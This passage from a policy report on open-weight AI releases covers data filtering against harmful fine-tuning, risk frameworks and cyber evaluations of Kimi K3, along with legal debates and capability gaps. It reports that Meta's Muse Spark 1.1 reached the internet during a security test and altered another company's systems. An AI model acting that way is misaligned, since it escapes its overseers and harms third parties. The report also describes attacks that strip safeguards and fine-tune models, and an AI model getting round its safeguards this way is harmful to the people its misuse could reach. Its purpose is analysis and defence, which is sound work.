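The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on biological text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly broke those other defences, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

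The ten-thousand-step attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. A larger model would cost more to attack. The attacker also has to find suitable text, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone able to find the right document could read it without the model. That argument is weaker for novices, who may not know what to look for or how to interpret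 it.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with much less effect. Among other measures, it cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without these cuts to its biology data, and found similar biology scores. A model may still learn a fact that appears in its training data 50 times instead of 100, so halving the data is a much weaker test of filtering than removing nearly all the data.

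*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering to models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. It reports that removing viral proteins from the training data mainly reduced performance on tasks involving viruses, and reduced it more in larger models. The stronger effect in larger models is encouraging because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small. The 2026 paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

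Filtering training data moves part of the release decision to before training. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, filtering the data at that point means paying to train the model again. A developer that intends to publish the weights therefore needs to decide before training what the model should never learn.

### A framework for open-weight releases

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It identifies which measures in an earlier framework for advanced AI depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and proposes substitutes for open-weight models. Z.ai publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, so the guidance applies to its own business.

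The framework's central rule is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Developers should judge it by the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and treat tests under harmful fine-tuning as a necessary step. They should also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. A hacking model is less dangerous, for example, if defenders can repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

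| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone modifies the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection | Restrict access or release in stages, for example by hosting the model while reviewing the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

A developer can move an unpublished model from the yellow zone to the red zone by withholding it. If the developer learns after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework includes only responses by the rest of society.

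Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's example of a staged release. According to Z.ai, vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and offered the model through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower the danger level should be for open weights, so two developers could follow it carefully and place the same model in different zones. Each would have a commercial reason to choose green. The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. That is hard to reconcile with its premise that a developer loses control of published weights.

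### What privacy researchers ask of a test

European privacy regulators face a similar problem when a model has learned from personal data, because its weights may retain details about individuals. EU data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data, so a company may want to share weights on the grounds that nobody could identify a person from them. If the company is wrong, withdrawing the file won't protect those individuals.

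In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. The draft requires the chance of identification to be insignificant for every person in the data, and it calls for testing. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, object that the guidelines don't explain how to establish whether a test is any good.

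In a common privacy test, researchers attack a model by trying to tell whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If they fail, the data may be safe or the attack may have been weak. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. A company that checks 1,000 records should expect about one false alarm. Three or more false alarms would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so two real leaks on top of the usual false alarm could easily go unnoticed.

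They want researchers to validate each test on cases where the answer is known, then report the smallest leak it can reliably detect. Manufacturers of medical diagnostic tests already have to do something similar. Privacy researchers can sometimes avoid relying on attacks by using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the result. No comparable guarantee exists for a model's ability to help with a weapon, so developers depend more heavily on attacks that may be too weak to reveal it.

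Testers of dangerous abilities could also validate their methods. One team could train a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill into a model and hide it, and a second team could try to bring it out. After many trials, they would know how often the second team succeeds. The developer in the earlier example could publish only if its test caught at least 42% of harmful models. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, but they can't say by how much.

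Brännvall and colleagues also explain that the test depends on who receives the model. If the recipient is a known organisation that works under strict controls, a tester can assume that organisation's skills and equipment, but for a public release the tester has to consider what anyone could reasonably use in an attack. A developer that shares weights with a few secure laboratories can therefore justify a less demanding test than one that posts them online, provided the laboratories prevent leaks.

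### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability.

According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model the two bodies had tested, but well behind the best American hosted models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20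 tasks.

The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off some of the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal choosing between the products would therefore have found K3 less capable than the American models but also less likely to block a request.

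The scores are imprecise, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company. But an attacker can try more than once. If K3 succeeded one time in ten against poorly defended networks, someone who attacked 22 of them would have a 90% chance of getting into at least one.

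UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. They reported no biology tests and no harmful fine-tuning. The result therefore describes K3 roughly as Moonshot supplied it, with an attacker's basic tools, but the decision to publish also depended on what people could modify it to do.

Four days remained between the evaluation and the planned release. Moonshot had time to read the results and postpone publication, but four days was too short for a worst-case test of the kind OpenAI ran, which would have required access to the weights or a way to fine-tune the hosted model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights under a licence that permits people to use, modify and distribute them.

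Moonshot could have delayed the release, and the Chinese government could have told it to. UK AISI and CAISI could advise but had no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights. American officials could have restricted companies in the United States that hosted K3, but this would not have kept the weights private. The European Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August, six days after the planned release date.

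The case for stopping K3 based on these results was not overwhelming, since several hosted models were much better at hacking. But if K3 had reached step 28 on average, the evaluators would have had the same week to find out, and everyone outside China would have had the same four days to persuade Moonshot or Beijing to wait.

### Who makes the decision

In most cases the developer decides. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with little testing. It gives the example of Meta, which released the weights of its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

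The EU requires more of developers but leaves the initial release decision to them. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply if the developer publishes the weights. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting them, emphasises safeguards, documentation and warnings before release because developers can't easily monitor open weights afterwards. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to publish, but the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall later, when copies may be out of reach.

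A person who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly alters its abilities or risks. This rule is useful when a bank fine-tunes a model for its customers, but it won't deter someone who is already breaking the law.

MacCarthy writes that the voluntary review President Trump ordered in June 2026 apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) also opposes a ban and compares talk of one to earlier American campaigns against Chinese technology.

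MacCarthy thinks the exemption goes too far. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a contractor's mistake had let its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse the new model from the testing the old one needed.

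In worst-case testing, reviewers remove a model's refusals themselves and measure what it can do, because an attacker would have the same capabilities available. This makes much weaker the objection that reviewing open weights is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. The objection is sound if reviewers check only whether the model refuses dangerous requests. MacCarthy's reply, that people can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards as well, is a less effective answer.

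Congress is considering stronger powers. The MONITOR Act, the Senate bill, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. It fits open weights best because the government would decide while the developer still had every copy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe two other proposals of December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could find a problem before release. None of the three is law, and none would give the United States control over a company that publishes from China.

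### The free-speech objection

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing until officials approve. Approval before release is the most useful form of control over open weights, but also the one that most resembles prior restraint.

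The dispute begins with whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights because of what they do, whatever they might express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even when applied to source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online.

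Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The article accepts that its claim is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI.

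People don't read a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. The argument from function seems stronger when the government is concerned about a measurable ability, such as breaking into computers. It would be much weaker if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's answers about politics, and a vaguely worded law might let them.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal status of weights unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly to prevent a showing, and prove that the film was unprotected. A licensing law for weights could include similar deadlines, clear standards and access to a judge.

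These protections would limit arbitrary refusals, but they conflict with the case for a stricter standard of proof. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of harm was too high to publish the model. If the government had to prove the model was dangerous, it would fail, because the model was more likely to be safe than dangerous. A short deadline could also prevent evaluators from finishing a worst-case test.

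The government might have a slightly stronger case for blocking a release because nobody can retrieve published weights. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing secret documents about the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Permanence supports the claim that damage would be irreparable, but not that it would be certain or immediate, which is much harder to prove for a general-purpose model that most people would use harmlessly.

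### Whether current tests are good enough

A developer can defend publication by showing that the model is too weak to do serious harm, even after an expert has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI relied mainly on this argument for gpt-oss. Current tests can support the argument fairly well when a model falls far short of dangerous capability. If a skilled team spends heavily on training a model to hack and it still can't attack a simple network without hints, a somewhat better team probably won't make it capable of expert-level hacking. The developer should still leave a wide margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

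As models improve, fewer of them will be weak enough for this argument to apply. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level. The developer of such a model would have to show that its safeguards will hold after publication, and the evidence for that is much poorer. Data filtering is the most promising method, but in *Deep Ignorance* an attacker could get around it by supplying the missing information. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that researchers' tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

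A worst-case test can give a developer good reason to withhold a model, because if the testers can make it dangerous, others probably can too. A clean result is harder to use when the model is close to a dangerous level, because the developer can't calculate how far to lower its estimate of the risk without knowing how often the test misses a harmful model. Until researchers have measured the test's error rate, the developer could host the model without releasing its weights.

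## Whether permanence matters when similar models exist

A developer that hosts a model and keeps its weights private protects the public only if nobody else publishes a model that can do the same things. After the June 2026 shutdown, for instance, Anthropic reported that an open-weight model could reproduce the Fable 5 behaviour that had alarmed officials. If an equivalent is already public, another release adds little danger, and it hardly matters that the developer can't take it back. So developers and regulators need to know how much danger a release adds, and how soon someone else would have released an equivalent model.

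### How to estimate what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the danger of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create beyond what hosted models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

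They propose estimating marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to it.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
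6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six showed on its own that open weights had increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws. Attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use them first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully for this. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and some had already harmed victims this way.

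The February 2024 judgment about security flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Open-weight models can now write working exploits, so applying the same six steps today might lead to a different judgment.

Whether permanence matters also depends on which existing model is used for comparison. An open-weight model adds almost no risk if people can already download an equally capable one. Compared with an equally capable hosted model, it adds the risk that comes from losing monitoring, account bans and withdrawal. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those controls work well, because people can get around a hosted model's safeguards too.

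They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The second limit matters a good deal for withdrawal because withdrawal is most useful against surprises. An assessor can't compare a model with existing tools for a kind of misuse no one has yet imagined.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models in months. They take an open-weight model's score, find an earlier hosted model that scored about the same, and count the time between the two releases.

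The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap from the length of tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by leading hosted models. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June.

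Two of the estimates cover only hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability.

| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
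| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |

All of these gaps are shorter than a year, but the differences between them are hard to interpret. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are.

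It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI's latest figure for the lag in hacking is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's figure for hacking came later than UK AISI's and is at the upper end of its range, though the two used different tests. UK AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

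Models a few months apart can still differ a lot in what they can do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement over GLM-5.2's ability to match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at working independently. But CAISI's tests found GLM-5.2 weaker at hacking than Opus 4.8 and well behind the best American models.

A release can also add risk by making an existing ability cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro did worse, but an attacker who can tolerate many failures might still choose V4-Pro because it is the cheapest.

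### Following other releases or setting a new open frontier

The lag between hosted and open-weight models shows roughly how long new abilities stay under their providers' control. The effect of a single release also depends on which other open-weight models are available. If people can already download one that is as good, withholding the new model keeps almost nothing out of circulation. But if the new model would be the best open-weight model, publishing it lets people run its new abilities without a provider's safeguards for the first time. Withholding it would delay that until another developer releases a comparable model.

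In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but 6 to 7 months behind the hosted ones.

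Z.ai restricted access to its model for two weeks, which gave selected security firms a head start, and then gave up its power to withdraw the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary controls with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped write, recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best hosted models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter testing for those well below them. This sensibly saves effort on weak models. But a model some months behind the best hosted ones can still be the first dangerous model that a criminal can keep a copy of, so the level of testing should also depend on how the model compares with the best open-weight models already available.

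The framework also warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If ten releases each raised the risk of some attack by 5% over the previous level, the total increase would be 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A developer that always compares its model with the latest rival would not notice this total increase.

Developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. If two developers plan to publish equivalent models a month apart, the first can say its release only makes the capabilities available a month earlier, and the second can say its release adds nothing. Both may be right about their own release, but the public would have been protected for longer if both had waited. Getting both to wait would require an agreement between them or a rule that covers both.

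A rule in one country may not be enough. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the leading hosted models, while the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the US government had blocked Ergo, people could still have downloaded a more capable model from China. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, made this point in its 2024 *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, saying that the risks persist whatever the United States does if other countries capable of building such models don't restrict them.

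Holding a model back therefore delays open access to its abilities only if no equivalent is already available, and the delay usually lasts months.

### Permanence as a benefit

Users of open-weight models often want the permanence that worries regulators. UK AISI calls published weights "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate", but also says that publishing a dangerous model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

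Scientists need this stability to repeat each other's experiments. If a company retires the hosted model used in a study, nobody can run the study again on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that regular retirements had already undermined research. They added that weights alone aren't enough for some work. To find out where a model's biases came from, for example, researchers also need its training data, which most developers don't publish.

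The June 2026 shutdown gave businesses a reason to want permanence too, and other suppliers quickly exploited it. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2, and according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), Rio de Janeiro's city government also published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The paper reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its new model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

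Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the model announcements as deliberate responses to the shutdown. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in response, since it released the model within days, on 13 June by their account and on 16 June by CAISI's. The shutdown more likely affected the advertising. The shutdown was still a fair selling point, because customers outside the United States had lost Fable 5 for 19 days over a dispute they had no part in.

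On 24 July 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, after reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The signatories argue that open weights keep customers from being locked into one supplier and let them control their own data. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people will find and fix flaws if they can inspect the models.

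Some evidence supports the claim about defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A company with its own copy of a model can examine an attack without sending sensitive records to anyone else or having a provider's filters misclassify its work as hacking.

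Only users who can run their own copies get the full benefit of permanence, since a host can still cut off its customers. Many of the users who benefit most run small models that pose little danger. Mozilla, for example, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not affect the farmers' model.

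The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open-weight models run on, Together AI and Featherless charge to host the models, and DoorDash saves money by using them. Mozilla, which published one of the estimates of the gap, signed too. OpenAI also signed, although The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* says it was reportedly still lobbying against open weights.

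### Why blocking a release might need strong evidence

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that governments may sometimes have to block a model. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that a government should first have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with hosted models and other tools?
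- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely send people to another country or website for the same thing?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this line, but he thought one eventually would. He would address lesser dangers by regulating whoever controls each step. For example, developers would be responsible for testing and release decisions, and companies that build products would be responsible for what they allow a model to do. He has a business interest in openness because he co-founded Acquia, a company built around Drupal.

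Buytaert once wanted something like an FDA for software. He now thinks car regulation is a better model, because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Cars have safety standards, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their liquor licences.

Like the First Amendment protections, his test puts the burden of proof on the government. A government that followed it would allow some releases whose expected harm exceeded their expected benefit, because it couldn't clearly prove the danger. Officials would also find it harder to block a model on a vague suspicion or to protect a favoured company. The test applies only to government orders, so a developer could still hold back its own model on weaker evidence.

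*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Kevin Hassett's proposal, opposes any requirement for approval before release. It says the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took up to ten more years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. It cites unnamed experts who estimate that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay argues that regulators are too cautious because people blame them for a drug that kills but rarely for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. It adds that large companies can handle the delay and paperwork, but start-ups and university laboratories often can't.

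The argument about blame is persuasive, since officials who block a useful model will rarely hear from the people it would have helped. The propranolol comparison is less exact for weights, because American patients couldn't get an unapproved drug from their pharmacy, but people could use a hosted version of a model while regulators examined its weights. During such a review, users would lose only the advantages of having their own copy. Those advantages are small for most office workers, but a rural clinic without reliable internet may be unable to use the model without its own copy.

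Opponents of blocking a model sometimes claim both that an equivalent is coming anyway and that delay would deprive users of large benefits. Those claims are hard to combine, because the sooner an equivalent arrives, the less time users go without the benefits. Supporters of blocking have the same difficulty if they claim that it provides large protection while depriving users of little.

### Amodei's case for testing first

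In late July 2026, days after the industry letter, Anthropic published a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

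His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish the weights. But he also fears that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He writes that open-weight models may pose a higher risk here because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would have to be global and include China to work, which he thinks is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

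Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a counterexample. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, but a defence would take years to put in place even in the best case.

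If he is right, a late discovery would be especially dangerous. Someone might find a way to get biological weapons advice out of a model two years after its release, when nobody could withdraw or repair the copies. Similar open-weight models wouldn't reduce the danger, because the same method might work on them too.

Amodei presents the imbalance in biology as a worry that tests should examine, and he gives no measurements. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the debate, because it sells access to hosted models that compete with cheap open-weight ones. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of talking down open weights for that reason, but also notes that Amodei has been just as willing to warn about Anthropic's own models. Tests that applied equally to hosted models would cost Anthropic money too, though a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one.

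### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes neither side. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, but argues that trying to indefinitely keep dangerous abilities from spreading would fail and would threaten people's freedom.

Toner's reason is that the first model to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive, but matching it gets cheaper every year. Nuclear weapons never became cheap this way, but she asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Watching everyone who could run a dangerous AI model would become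 just as intrusive. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

Toner proposes treating the time between an ability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to prepare defences. Against hacking, governments could train the operators of power grids and other essential services, and software companies could build the best new models into defensive tools. Against biological attacks, companies that make custom DNA could screen orders, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor diseases more closely and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

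She supports temporary limits on publication because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also help, since people can start preparing sooner. On this view, withholding weights can help even if it doesn't keep the ability out of circulation forever. The value of a six-month delay depends largely on whether people use it to prepare.

Preparation may not be enough. Toner warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast, and that a new technique could eliminate it by suddenly making models people already have much better at hacking. She also excludes the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because they have no experience of adapting to that. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little evidence on how well such defences work and that known spending on them is small compared with investment in AI.

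### Software patches and vaccines

Adapting to hacking is easier, because a software company can repair a flaw quickly and send the repair to every user over the internet. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 previously unknown security flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, after finding them with Mythos Preview, a hosted model (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). According to jyn, in *A year to fix security*, two programmes that used leading models to find and fix flaws, Glasswing and Daybreak, also helped companies and governments before open-weight models caught up.

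But a repair protects only people who install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the organisation usually keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after fixing them, because some users are slow to update. Attackers can also learn from the repair. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. Z.ai had published the model's weights by then, so nobody could switch it off while Mozilla found a faster way to deliver updates.

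Other organisations move more slowly than a browser maker. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open weights, as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A hospital may have old equipment that it can't update without interrupting care.

Vaccines take longer still. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest in history, and they took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first American authorisation, plus many more months to reach most people. The measured gaps between hosted and open-weight models are mostly three to seven months. A government that started developing a vaccine when a hosted model first became dangerous would probably still be working on it when an open-weight equivalent appeared. It would also have to guess which virus an attacker would choose. DNA screening and mask stockpiles suit a short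 gap better, because they work against many threats and governments can prepare them in advance.

The buffer for biology may already be running out. In April 2025 Toner thought it had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, and several companies added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that their models could give such help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. General ability isn't a measure of skill in biology, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 can help someone make a weapon. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with, and anyone running a copy of GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards.

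### The facts in dispute

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that published weights are permanent and that many open-weight models do more good than harm. They disagree about matters that further evidence could help to settle:

- How long would it take another developer to publish an equivalent? The measured gaps compare open-weight models with hosted ones, so they don't directly show how far the best open-weight developer is ahead of the next.
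- Do attackers or defenders gain more from having their own copy? The answer may differ between hacking and biology, and the public evidence on biology is much thinner.
- Can people finish the necessary defences before the ability spreads? For software, researchers could measure how quickly hospitals and power companies install repairs. For biology, governments could test how quickly they can detect an outbreak and distribute protective equipment.
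- How much do users lose if they get hosted access and no weights? That depends on how often providers change, restrict or retire the models people rely on.
- How likely are tests before release to find a dangerous ability? Amodei would let test results decide, and Buytaert would require them to show a catastrophic danger clearly, so both need tests that rarely miss one.
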